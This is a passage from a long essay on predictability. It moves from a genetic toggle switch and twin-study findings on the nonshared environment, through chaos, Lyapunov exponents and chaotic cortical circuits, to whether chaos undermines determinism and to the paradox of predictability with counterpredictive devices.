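So either x = y or xy = 1. If x = y, then x³ + x = 4, and both amounts are about 1.38. If xy = 1, then x + y = 4, and the amounts are 2 + √3 and 2 − √3. The circuit therefore has three points of balance:

- x = 1.38, y = 1.38
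- x = 3.73, y = 0.27
- x = 0.27, y = 3.73

The even balance is unstable. Suppose x rises slightly to 1.48 and y falls to 1.28. The cell now makes X at a rate of 1.52 and loses it at 1.48, so x keeps rising. It makes Y at 1.25 and loses it at 1.28, so y keeps falling. As x rises, X represses Y further, and the gap widens until the cell settles at (3.73, 0.27). If y had started ahead, the cell would have settled at (0.27, 3.73).

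A cell that starts with none of either protein is exactly on the dividing line. In the equations, it would move to the even balance and stay there. In a real cell, molecules collide at random, so one protein soon outnumbers the other. *Engineering Cell Fate with Adaptive Feedback Control* describes 1,000 simulated runs of a similar switch, all starting from zero with small random disturbances. The two outcomes were about equally likely.

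Biologists have also built this switch in living cells. *Balancing a genetic toggle switch by real-time feedback control and periodic forcing* describes how Gardner and Collins put two genes whose proteins repress each other into *E. coli*. One protein is the repressor from the lactose system that Jacob and Monod studied. Bacteria that start with neither protein end up in one state or the other by chance, then stay there unless someone adds a chemical that flips the switch. According to *Hybrid T-Helper Cells*, biologists now treat the circuit as a standard model of how a cell commits to one of two types.

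The genome in this example corresponds to the equations, including the number 4. Someone who knew the equations perfectly could list the two possible outcomes but could not say which one a particular cell would reach. To predict that, they would have to measure x and y early on to see which was larger. Although the equations are deterministic, the outcome is hard to predict because it depends on a difference that may be tiny at the start. Small differences also grow in chaotic systems, but here the growth stops once the cell has settled into one outcome.

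### How development damps noise

The same switch also protects a cell from noise after it has settled. Suppose a disturbance cuts x to 2 and raises y to 1 in a cell at (3.73, 0.27). The cell still has more X than Y, so it returns to its earlier state. In Waddington's landscape, the ball is well down one valley, where a nudge no longer changes its course.

Most of development has to work reliably, or few eggs would produce a working animal. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* compares a complete map of one fruit fly's brain with a partial map of another's. The number of cells of each type and the strongest connections are largely the same in both. The mushroom body, which flies use for learning about smells, varies much more. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* reports that, in another part of the brain, one group of neurons connects only to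 the right-hand side in about 95 per cent of normal flies and to both sides in the other 5 per cent.

Development can even correct for an obvious mistake. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* describes images of more than 6,000 fly brains, in which a neuron had occasionally grown abnormally. In one brain, a fibre had crossed to the wrong side but still reached the matching target there.

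A genome can make the general plan of a brain very predictable while leaving some of the details to chance. Those details can matter a great deal to how individuals differ, because the parts that development controls tightly are the same in everyone.

### The search for what makes twins different

In human twin studies, developmental noise is part of E, the nonshared environment, which also includes individual experiences and measurement error. The name is misleading because E need not include anything most people would call an environment. The psychologist Robert Plomin says in *Nonshared environment* (2022) that "nongenetic" would be a more accurate label.

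Plomin and Denise Daniels drew attention to E in 1987, when they asked why children in the same family are so different. They hoped to find systematic causes, such as parents treating siblings differently, or siblings having different friends and teachers. They also considered the "gloomy prospect" that the important causes might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events" such as accidents and illnesses. They thought this would be a dead end for research, and that it made sense to look for systematic causes first.

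Researchers spent the next three decades looking for the specific environmental differences responsible, and mostly failed. Parents who treat two siblings differently may be responding to genetic differences between them, so the cleanest test is to compare identical twins and see, for example, whether the twin who was treated more harshly had more problems later. In 2000, Turkheimer described a review he and Mary Waldron had done of 43 studies that related differences in siblings' environments to differences in how the siblings turned out. The nonshared environment accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour, but the measured differences in environment typically accounted for less than 2 per cent.

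Later, larger studies have been no better at explaining these differences. Plomin describes one that followed 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. Parents' ratings of many features of the twins' environments predicted only 0.2 per cent of the nonshared variation in behaviour problems at 21. In another study, researchers interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from major depression. Only one pair blamed a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence.

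### Two versions of the gloomy prospect

Turkheimer concluded that "the gloomy prospect is true". He summarised the evidence in three "laws" of behaviour genetics. The first is that all human behavioural traits are heritable, the second that growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes, and the third that a substantial part of the variation in complex behaviour is explained by neither genes nor families.

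On his account, the third law holds because development is interactive. Each experience changes how a person responds to the next one and which experiences they go on to have, so the same event can push two people in different directions. Turkheimer (2015), in *Weak Genetic Explanation 17 Years Later*, borrows Bateson's example of a mother who rewards her son with ice cream for eating his spinach. The boy might grow up to love or hate spinach, ice cream or his mother.

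Families could therefore matter a lot without making siblings alike. If a divorce makes one twin more independent and the other more anxious, the divorce counts as nonshared environment even though both twins lived through it. Turkheimer thinks the prospect is gloomy only for social scientists, and that nobody would want to live in a world where it was false. He later proposed using the unexplained variation as a measure of human agency.

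Plomin eventually accepted the gloomy prospect too, but he gives chance inside the body a larger role. Plomin and Kawakami (2025), in *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development*, argue that the shared environment accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability in childhood and almost none by early adulthood. Years of schooling are an exception, as the shared environment has a lasting influence that accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation. To explain the nonshared part of the variation in adult cognitive ability, they propose "random endogenous processes", meaning chance events that arise within the body or mind.

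One such process is mutation. Cells occasionally miscopy their DNA as they divide, and Plomin notes that identical twins differ by about five early mutations on average. He also relies on the mollies and on an experiment in which researchers split mouse embryos to make identical twins, then placed some pairs together in one foster mother and divided others between two. Twins from different wombs were as alike as twins from the same womb. This is good evidence that the womb made little difference, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the egg, because each pair came from a single egg.

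The animal experiments are an awkward model for adult intelligence. A fly's wiring and a molly's swimming style last, but Plomin and Kawakami stress that nonshared influences on cognitive ability mostly do not carry over from one age to the next. They suggest that these influences may come from passing changes in attention, motivation and emotion. That is plausible, but such changes are a different kind of randomness from the chance route a neuron takes in the embryo.

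The size of the nonshared environment's effect is also uncertain. The manuscript version of *Nature, nurture and nonshared environment in cognitive development* attributes 50 per cent of the variation in adults' cognitive ability to genes, none to the shared environment and 10 per cent to measurement error, which leaves 40 per cent for the nonshared environment. This implies that adult identical twins correlate at only about 0.5. The supplement gives an average correlation of 0.85 from 34 older studies of identical twins. If that figure applied to adults, the nonshared environment would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation after subtracting measurement error. The older figure may be too high for adults, because most research on cognitive ability has involved children, who still share a home.

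### How far apart are identical twins?

A correlation of 0.5 between identical twins sounds high, but it leaves them surprisingly far apart. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between twins is r. The difference between the twins then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2r. The average size of a bell-curve quantity centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so:

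average gap = √(2/π) × √(2 − 2r) = 2 × √((1 − r)/π)

If the correlation (r) between identical twins is 0.5, the average gap between them is 0.80 standard deviations. For two strangers, whose r is 0, it is 1.13. On a scale like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, the average gap would be 12 points for the twins and 17 for the strangers. Sharing all their genes and a home would make the twins' gap only 29 per cent smaller. In about a quarter of twin pairs, the gap would be larger than the average gap between strangers.

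Real correlations vary a lot from trait to trait. The table uses figures for identical twins from *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*. The gaps are approximate because symptom scores don't closely follow a bell curve.

| Pair | Correlation | Average gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Two strangers | 0 | 1.13 |
| Identical twins, depression symptoms at 12 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
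| Identical twins, general psychiatric symptoms at 18 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Identical twins, ADHD symptoms at 12 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| One person taking an IQ test twice | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The correlation between identical twins also limits how well anyone could predict a trait from genes and the shared home. A predictor with only that information has to make the same prediction for both twins, however much computing power it has. If the twins correlate at 0.5, its R² cannot be higher than 0.5.

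### Chance, small causes and measurement error

The last row of the table shows that some of the gap between twins is measurement error. When the same person takes a good IQ test twice, two weeks apart, the scores differ by about five points on average. Researchers can estimate this error by testing people twice. If a test has a reliability of 0.8 and identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5, error makes up 20 per cent of the variation in scores, and real differences between twins make up 30 per cent. But retesting can't fully separate error from real change. If someone does worse on the second test because they slept badly, their ability to solve problems really was lower that day.

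Many small causes are even harder to separate from chance. Geneticists once looked for a few genes with large effects on behaviour, but eventually found thousands of variants with tiny effects. Plomin thinks the nonshared environment could also consist of thousands of minor experiences, which wearable devices and online records might one day pick up. He expects the search to be much harder than the genetic one. Unlike geneticists, who can search the whole genome, researchers have no complete list of experiences to test, and the effects of experiences may not simply add up.

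Failing to find a cause therefore doesn't show that there isn't one. A study of 26 mollies did not detect an influence from the mother, but a later study of 107 found a large one. The fly experiments show that the wiring doesn't come from the fly's genes or from any environmental difference that anyone has identified, but the molecular collisions that settle which neuron goes where might still follow deterministic laws.

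Plomin defines randomness as unpredictability, and by that definition much of the nonshared environment may well be random. He and Kawakami also say that scientists need to move from a belief in determinism to a probabilistic view, but that doesn't follow from unpredictability. The two-gene switch is fully deterministic, yet someone who knows only its equations can't predict which way a cell will go.

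## Does chaos put human behaviour beyond prediction?

A forecast for the two-gene switch stays accurate once one protein is clearly ahead, but in a chaotic system, such as the billiard table with the curved obstacle, every measurement eventually stops being useful for prediction. If a brain or a life is chaotic in this way, even a complete theory of human behaviour would give only short-term forecasts.

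### How long a forecast lasts

The Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, measures how fast small differences in the starting state grow or shrink. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after a time t is roughly:

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, averaged over a long stretch of the path. If λ is negative, the two copies come together. If it is positive, they separate, and the system is chaotic. (A system with many variables has many exponents, and the largest one decides.)

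The prediction horizon follows directly. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error d₀ and can tolerate an error of a. The forecast fails at the time T when the error has grown to a:

a = d₀ × e^(λT), so T = (1/λ) × ln(a/d₀)

In a chaotic system, the length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the first measurement. Making that measurement ten times more precise adds the same amount of time to the forecast, however precise it already was.

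A rule with one variable shows how this works. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. The table lists two sequences, one starting at 0.300 and the other at 0.301.

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
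| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The gap shrinks at step 3, but on average it doubles at each step. We can see why by writing x as sin²(πθ), where θ is between 0 and 1. Then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ), which is sin²(2πθ). So the rule doubles θ and drops any whole-number part, and an error in θ doubles too. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

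With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula gives a horizon of log₂(100), or 6.6 steps, and in the table the gap passes 0.1 at step 7. If the first measurement were a billion times more precise, the horizon would grow by only log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30 steps. A computer that stores numbers to 16 digits can no longer follow the true sequence after about 50 steps, even though the rule fits on one line.

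### When better measurement stops helping

In that example a forecaster can always extend the forecast a little further. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is impossible in some systems.

Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and small eddies change faster than large ones. An error about the smallest eddies soon spoils the forecast for eddies twice their size, then for eddies twice as large again, until it reaches the largest weather systems. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as big changes in about 0.63 of the time. Suppose the last jump, from eddies half the largest size to the largest, takes 5 days. The jump before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2 days, and so on:

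5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Measuring smaller and smaller eddies adds more terms at the start of the chain, but those terms shrink so quickly that the total never passes 13.5 days. Lorenz's own model gave a limit of two to three weeks for the largest weather systems. His equations were deterministic, so a forecast from a perfect measurement would never fail, but any error, however small, would lead to the same limit.

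The result depends on small eddies changing faster than large ones. If eddies of every size took the same time to change, each further halving would extend the prediction by the same amount of time, as in the one-variable rule.

Knowing how far ahead a system can be predicted helps people decide what to spend on forecasting. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, give the example of farmers who need forecasts with 80 per cent accuracy. If weather forecasts are that accurate only up to ten days ahead, spending heavily on monthly forecasts would not help farmers.

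### One extra spike

Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. If a brain is chaotic, adding a single spike should eventually change the timing of most of the others.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, tested how a small disturbance spreads in the brains of living rats. They recorded from neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in the area that handles touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. From this they calculated that each neuron's voltage must fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to what the whiskers touch. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire, because the exact timing of spikes is too noisy.

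Each extra spike can't keep causing 28 more at every step. If each of those 28 spikes caused 28 more, and so on, there would be about 22,000 extra spikes after three steps and 17 million after five, and the animal would have a seizure. Something must limit the growth, and the obvious candidate is inhibition, since many neurons make their targets less likely to fire.

Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, studied inhibition in a simple computer model of up to 100,000 neurons. All the neurons were inhibitory, and each received signals from about 1,000 others and fired about ten times a second. When the researchers deleted one spike, the neurons it would have inhibited fired slightly more. Those extra spikes inhibited other neurons, and the network's overall firing rate returned to normal almost at once. On average, one extra spike made up for the missing one.

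The overall firing rate therefore barely changed, but within milliseconds the pattern of which neurons fired when was completely different from that in a run without the deletion. The gap between the two runs grew exponentially at a rate of about 9,000 per second, so knowing the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by less than a thousandth of a second.

This network isn't chaotic by the usual definition. In *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits* (2012), Monteforte and Wolf point out that all its Lyapunov exponents are negative, so it is formally stable. When they made a tiny change to the neurons' voltages instead of deleting a spike, the change died out. They describe the network's possible paths as a tangle of tubes. A disturbance that stays inside a tube fades, but one that crosses into a neighbouring tube puts the network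 on a path that quickly diverges from the old one.

So a forecaster who knew this model's state precisely enough to pick the right tube could predict it indefinitely, but with slightly less precision the forecast would fail within milliseconds. The tubes also get narrower as the network grows, and would be about ten times narrower with 100 times as many neurons.

### More realistic models

Real neurons also excite one another, and their spikes take time to start. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, varied how abruptly spikes begin. When spikes began gradually, many neurons were close to firing, and small disturbances grew almost continuously. When spikes began abruptly, the network was nearly stable for long stretches, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos. The same shift appeared in a model of a column of cortex with 77,169 neurons, four layers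 and about 285 million connections. Neurons in real cortex start their spikes abruptly, which suggests that chaos in real circuits also comes in short bursts.

The strongly and weakly chaotic networks had almost identical firing rates and irregularity. Chaos could therefore be hard to detect in an animal, because ordinary spike recordings could look the same whether it was strong or weak.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used one of the most detailed simulations of brain tissue, a model of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex with about 36 million synapses. Because real synapses are unreliable, the model gave each synapse a random chance of failing. By one estimate, a synapse between two large cortical neurons in a living animal passes on a spike only about one time in ten.

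The researchers saved the simulation's complete state partway through a run and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the two runs' voltages had passed half of its eventual size. They then fixed the random numbers, which made the model deterministic, and added one spike to one neuron. The runs still drifted just as far apart, though more slowly. Even a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge.

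Then they gave the model spikes that other researchers had recorded in a rat's thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, while its whiskers moved. The same input now produced similar responses on different runs, and a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments every time. Two runs with the same starting state still drifted apart, but only until they differed as much as any two runs with that input, which was not much. The input supplied at most about 7 per cent of the connections onto the neurons in any layer. Most neurons became reliable only when the connections within the cortex were working, so the same connections that amplified noise also spread the reliable response.

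This is the best evidence that a chaotic circuit can still respond predictably, but it comes from a simulation that received identical input on every run. The input from a real whisker touching a surface is never identical from one touch to the next.

### Evidence from living brains

London and colleagues worked with anaesthetised animals, whose brains behave differently from waking ones. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, did a similar experiment in awake, resting mice. They used a laser to make single neurons in the visual cortex fire, usually one to seven times within about a tenth of a second, and filmed 100 to 300 neighbours. About 15 per cent of the neighbours fired more and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. A computer given only the neighbours' activity identified the neuron the laser had hit, from up to ten possibilities, with about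 60 per cent accuracy. Guessing would have been right 10 to 25 per cent of the time.

The effect was widespread but brief, and the information about which neuron had fired disappeared soon after the laser stopped. Doubling the number of triggered spikes raised the neighbours' response by only about a fifth. The results matched a simulation in which each spike led to about one more on average, so activity neither died out at once nor grew uncontrollably.

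These experiments show amplification, but chaos also requires the gap between two nearly identical brain states to keep growing. Nobody can return a living brain to the same state and run it again, so researchers apply statistical tests to recordings. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, a 2026 review, reports one study which found that the waking brain was near the border between order and chaos, and that anaesthesia and seizures moved it away. However, according to *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, which uses such a test, researchers can measure degrees of chaos with some certainty only in simulations, because noise in a recording can distort the result.

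Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani (2026) started with three equations that were chaotic for 87 per cent of the settings they tried. Adding two kinds of feedback found in the cortex turned the chaos into a regular cycle. But they took the equations from ecology, as the simplest chaotic ones available, so the result shows only that feedback can remove chaos. On present evidence, the cortex amplifies small disturbances, and its exact pattern of spikes probably can't be predicted more than a fraction of a second ahead.

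### Why the spikes may not matter

People can predict one another's behaviour over much longer periods than anyone could predict the exact activity of their neurons. If a driver sees a red light 50 metres ahead, a passenger can be fairly sure that the car will have stopped five seconds later, which is far beyond any plausible horizon for predicting the driver's exact pattern of spikes.

One reason is averaging. Suppose a neuron fires five times on average in half a second, and its spikes come at random. The count will typically differ from that average by √5, or about 2.2 spikes, which is 45 per cent. If 10,000 such neurons together control a movement, their total averages 50,000 spikes and typically differs from that by about 224, which is less than half of one per cent. In the extreme case of Monteforte and Wolf's deleted spike, the pattern changed completely but the total stayed almost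 the same.

Neurons' spikes average out only if they are more or less independent. In the networks that Engelken and colleagues simulated, the correlation between pairs of neurons was weak and became weaker as the networks grew. In a real brain, changes in alertness or mood affect many neurons at once, so their effects don't cancel out.

Feedback is probably more important. Someone reaching for a cup watches their hand and corrects it. If the hand starts 8 centimetres off course and each correction removes half of the error, the error falls to 4 centimetres, then 2, then 1. Differences halve at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is −ln 2, the opposite of the exponent for the rule 4x(1 − x). Which spikes moved the arm therefore makes almost no difference to where the hand ends up.

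Habits and commitments do something similar over days and years. A woman who oversleeps because of a strange dream still goes to work at the same desk. By the afternoon, her day may be much as it would have been without the dream.

But a small disturbance does sometimes affect behaviour. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, trained mice to lick a spout for sugar water whenever a laser activated neurons in their whisker cortex. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. Earlier experiments had found that animals can sometimes detect strong stimulation of a single neuron. The mice had learned that this activity meant sugar, so a few spikes mattered more to them than most spikes do. Even so, the result shows that averaging doesn't always remove the effects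 of a few neurons.

In ordinary life, this is most likely to happen in close decisions. If the reasons for two options are almost equal, a slight difference in the brain might decide between them, like a nudge to Waddington's ball near the top of its landscape. Darwin had decided by the end of July 1838 to try his chance with Emma, so a stray spike in November might have changed the day he proposed but was unlikely to stop him from ever proposing.

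### Weather and climate

Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day six months from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Chaos limits how far ahead we can forecast the weather from the present state of the air. We can forecast climate further ahead because it depends on lasting conditions such as sunlight, oceans and greenhouse gases, which determine how often each kind of weather occurs.

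The one-variable rule also has a climate, in the sense that its long-run pattern is predictable. Someone who measured the starting number to three decimal places couldn't predict the value at step 1,000. But from almost any starting number, a third of the values will be below 0.25 in the long run, because doubling spreads θ evenly between 0 and 1 and sin²(πθ) is below 0.25 for a third of that range. If someone changes the 4 in the rule to 3.2, almost every sequence settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. So a person could predict the effect of changing the rule even if they couldn't predict any late value of the original sequence.

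Human behaviour seems to allow both kinds of forecast. A colleague may have no idea what will annoy a bad-tempered man next Thursday, yet be confident that he will lose his temper several times this year. Temperament, skills, debts and family ties change slowly and make some kinds of day more common than others, as the oceans and sunlight do for the weather.

The comparison with weather is imperfect because meteorologists have long records of the same climate, while each person lives only once. An illness or a move can also suddenly change the conditions of a person's life. Any forecast about one person therefore has to rely partly on data about similar people, and the differences between identical twins show how much such data can miss even when the resemblance is close.

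### Is a life chaotic?

A small event can change the course of a life, as when a man misses a train, talks to a stranger on the platform, marries her and moves to another country. People often describe lives as chaotic in the technical sense because of such events, but this is only an analogy, since nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for a human life.

To measure a Lyapunov exponent for human lives, researchers would need several things that nobody has: a list of the variables that make up the state of a life, a way to measure how far apart two lives are, and pairs of lives that start almost identical. They would then have to show that the distance between the lives in a pair grows exponentially while it is still small.

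Identical twins are the nearest thing to two lives with the same start, and they do grow apart in many ways. The cloned mollies also grew apart, with their differences in swimming widening over ten weeks. But two lives can grow apart without chaos, because different things keep happening to them. If each life receives a stream of small, independent accidents whose effects last, the typical gap grows with the square root of time, so the time must quadruple for the gap to double. In a chaotic system, the gap would keep doubling at regular intervals. Studies of twins are far too coarse to tell these patterns apart, especially since twins already differ at birth.

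Unlike the billiard table, a life is also open to outside influences. The stranger on the platform had her own reasons for being there, and no measurement of the man, however precise, would have included them. His life would be hard to forecast however stable he was.

The popular idea that the brain works chaotically goes well beyond the evidence. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) calls chaos a strong candidate for the basis of free will, but also states that there is no definite test for chaos in fluctuating biological data with many dimensions.

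### Does chaos make physics itself indeterministic?

Chaos, as described so far, limits prediction but does not challenge determinism. The physicists Del Santo and Gisin (2019) argue in *Physics without Determinism* that chaos also threatens determinism, even in the Newtonian physics that inspired Laplace.

Their argument is easiest to see in the rule that doubles θ. In binary, θ is a string of 0s and 1s after the point. Doubling it moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number removes the digit that has crossed the point. So 0.1011… becomes 0.011…, then 0.11…. At step 1,000, whether θ is above or below one half depends only on the 1,001st digit of the starting value. For the sequence to be determined for ever, the starting value must have infinitely many digits, all of them already settled.

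Del Santo and Gisin deny that any physical quantity has infinitely many settled digits. They argue that a finite volume of space can contain only a finite amount of information, while infinitely many digits can hold an infinite amount. On their view, a particle's position has a limited number of settled digits, and the later ones have no value yet. These missing digits hardly ever matter in a stable system, such as a pendulum, but in a chaotic system they soon determine what happens, so the future is open until they take a value.

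Newton's equations stay the same, and only the starting values change. The two physicists rejected simpler replacements for those values. Cutting every number off after a fixed number of digits doesn't work, because where the cut falls depends on whether one measures in centimetres or inches. Using only fractions doesn't work either, because a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, which isn't a fraction, and because every digit of a fraction is already fixed. The physicists admit that they still need to explain how and when an unsettled digit becomes settled, which is similar to the measurement problem in quantum physics.

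The usual reply is that a thing can be definite without containing any digits. Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, uses the example of a pencil whose length is √2 in one unit and some other number in another. The pencil has a length, but none of these numbers is physically part of it. Determinism needs only a definite state of the world at each moment, which we use numbers to describe.

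Changing the units doesn't remove the difficulty, although Kwok is right that the digits of a length depend on how we describe it. The ratio of two pencils' lengths is the same in every unit. If both lengths are perfectly definite, so is every digit of that ratio, and Del Santo and Gisin can still ask how two small objects could determine infinitely many digits. Kwok leaves open whether a definite length would itself carry infinite information.

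A better reason to doubt their argument is that the limit they rely on, the Bekenstein bound on information in a finite space, contains Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. In a purely classical world that constant would be zero, so there would be no limit and a pencil could have an exact length. The limit may well hold in the real world, but there quantum mechanics has replaced Newton's physics, and whether quantum mechanics is deterministic was already an open question. Gisin's argument does bear on that question, because Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics also needs particles with exact positions.

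No experiment can decide between the deterministic and indeterministic readings of classical physics, because Del Santo and Gisin designed their indeterministic reading to give the same predictions as the standard one. A prediction of a billiard ball's path would fail at the same moment whether the missing digits of its starting position were unknown or did not yet exist.

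## Could a perfect predictor tell people what they will do?

Suppose that a predictor with the powers of Laplace's imagined intelligence lives in a deterministic world and can talk to the people there. Chaos is no obstacle to it, because it knows the world's present state exactly. Even so, it could not always tell people correctly what they were about to do, as a box with two light bulbs can show.

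### The box with two bulbs

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red bulb and a green one. Someone feeds in a prediction of which bulb will light, and the box lights the other. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, gives a similar box a timetable:

1. The world is deterministic, so this morning's state of the world, together with the laws, fixes which bulb will light at noon.
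2. The predictor knows that state and those laws, so it can work out which bulb that will be.
3. At 11.59 the predictor has to announce its answer by pressing a red or a green button.
4. The box detects which button the predictor pressed, and at noon it lights the other bulb.

Let P be the prediction and A the bulb that lights, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The box is wired so that A = 1 − P. A correct prediction needs P = A, so P = 1 − P, which makes P one half. The box only has buttons for red and green, so no prediction can be correct.

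Steps 1 and 2 seem to guarantee a correct prediction, but steps 3 and 4 guarantee a wrong one. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability and the box a counterpredictive device. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, writes the device as a computer program of about a dozen lines. It prompts the user to predict whether it will print "true" or "false", then prints the opposite. Even a user who can read the code, and so understands the program completely, can't enter a correct prediction.

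No contradiction occurs in such a world. Suppose the predictor finds no answer that works and presses red because it has to press something. The state of the world that morning already fixed that it would press red and that the green bulb would light. Another predictor, watching silently from the next room, could have known both in advance. The predictor at the buttons might also know that the green bulb will light, but it cannot truthfully announce this.

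Most people are not like the box. If an action is something a person either does or doesn't do, there are only four ways to respond to an announcement about it:

- do it, whatever the announcement
- don't do it, whatever the announcement
- do whatever the predictor announces
- do the opposite of whatever the predictor announces

A driver who sees a red light will stop even if a passenger says, "You're going to stop," so announcing the prediction doesn't make it false. A very suggestible person would stop or keep driving, whichever the predictor announced. Every announcement would be false only if the person always did the opposite, like the diner in Takács's example, who hears a friend predict paella and orders something else to prove the friend wrong.

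### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical machine can completely predict its own future. He based part of his argument on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Takács reports that Popper concluded from this that even classical physics is indeterministic.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to studying the brain, imagined a brain as mechanical as clockwork and a computer that could read it without disturbing it. The computer might correctly predict what the brain's owner would do. But if the owner learned of the prediction, that would change the brain, and the prediction would be based on a state the brain was no longer in. Learning of a corrected prediction would change the brain again.

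In 1965 Michael Scriven described someone who wants to avoid prediction and has the same data and computing power as the predictor. Even if the prediction is never announced, this person can repeat the predictor's calculation and do the opposite of the result. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the following year that Scriven had assumed both sides have time to finish. The predictor's calculation has to account for the other person's, which in turn has to account for the predictor's. Giving either side more time can mean that the other needs more too, so it may be impossible for both to have enough.

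Ismael's box avoids this objection because its predictor can take as long as it needs before 11.59. After that, the box only has to detect a button press and switch on a bulb.

### Which assumption has to go?

The box is clearly possible, so Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, looks for the fault in the predictor. Dorst grants that *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* (Garrett and Joaquin, 2021) makes a compelling case for going no further than the fact that a predictor that is always right and a box that always proves it wrong can't both exist. But it is still reasonable to ask why the predictor fails when it knows so much.

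Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, who revived the debate in 2010, reject the assumption that everything in a deterministic world can be predicted from inside it. In Takács's account of their argument, the predictor has unlimited information and computing power but still fails, because its prediction is a physical event that helps cause what happens at noon. An observer outside the world would avoid this problem because its predictions would not be events in the world, so the box could not detect them.

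Takács thinks the deeper problem is self-prediction, and that announcing the prediction is only one way to cause it. Once the box responds to the predictor, the two form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself.

Ismael rejects the assumption that anything inside the world could know the world's complete state. In Newton's physics, influences can travel at any speed, so the predictor would need to know about everything that exists. However many facts it collects, it can't establish from them that nothing else exists. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so light that affects what happens at noon may still be on its way at 11.59, as with the star in Hoefer's example. For any future event, the predictor can't yet know about everything that could affect it.

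Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to know the complete state, because a lucky guess would do. Suppose it has collected all the facts about a Newtonian world and correctly guesses that there is nothing more to find. It can then calculate what will happen at noon from a true description of everything, yet the box still proves it wrong. Dorst also points out that a box can tolerate small errors, for example by responding the same way to any lever position within a certain range, so predicting it doesn't take perfect information.

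Dorst therefore gives up the assumption that a predictor with such a box in its future could know the laws of nature. This makes sense if the laws are only a summary of everything that ever happens, as some philosophers believe. The box's behaviour at noon is part of what the laws summarise, so the laws do not yet exist to be known at 11.59. Ismael proposed this solution in 2016 but later abandoned it. It works only if future events don't exist yet, and Dorst accepts that whether this fits with relativity is an open question.

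Syrakos's program is a good reason to doubt both of these solutions. The code plays the part of the laws, and a user who knows all of it and everything relevant about the computer will still lose, so the trouble doesn't seem to come from ignorance. Ismael partly agrees, because she adds an explanation that doesn't depend on missing information. Every route from the past to the bulb passes through the predictor's own announcement, so the predictor has to predict its own prediction before it can predict the bulb.

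Syrakos accepts determinism and predictability but rejects the assumption that the predictor's task makes sense. He imagines a row of dominoes and a heavy block that can go in either of two slots. In the nearer slot, the block holds up the last domino, and in the farther slot it lets the domino fall. The predictor has to put the block in the nearer slot to announce that the domino will fall, and in the farther slot to announce that it will stand. Without the words "predict" and "announce", the task is to hold the domino up and have it fall, or to let it fall and have it stand, which is obviously impossible.

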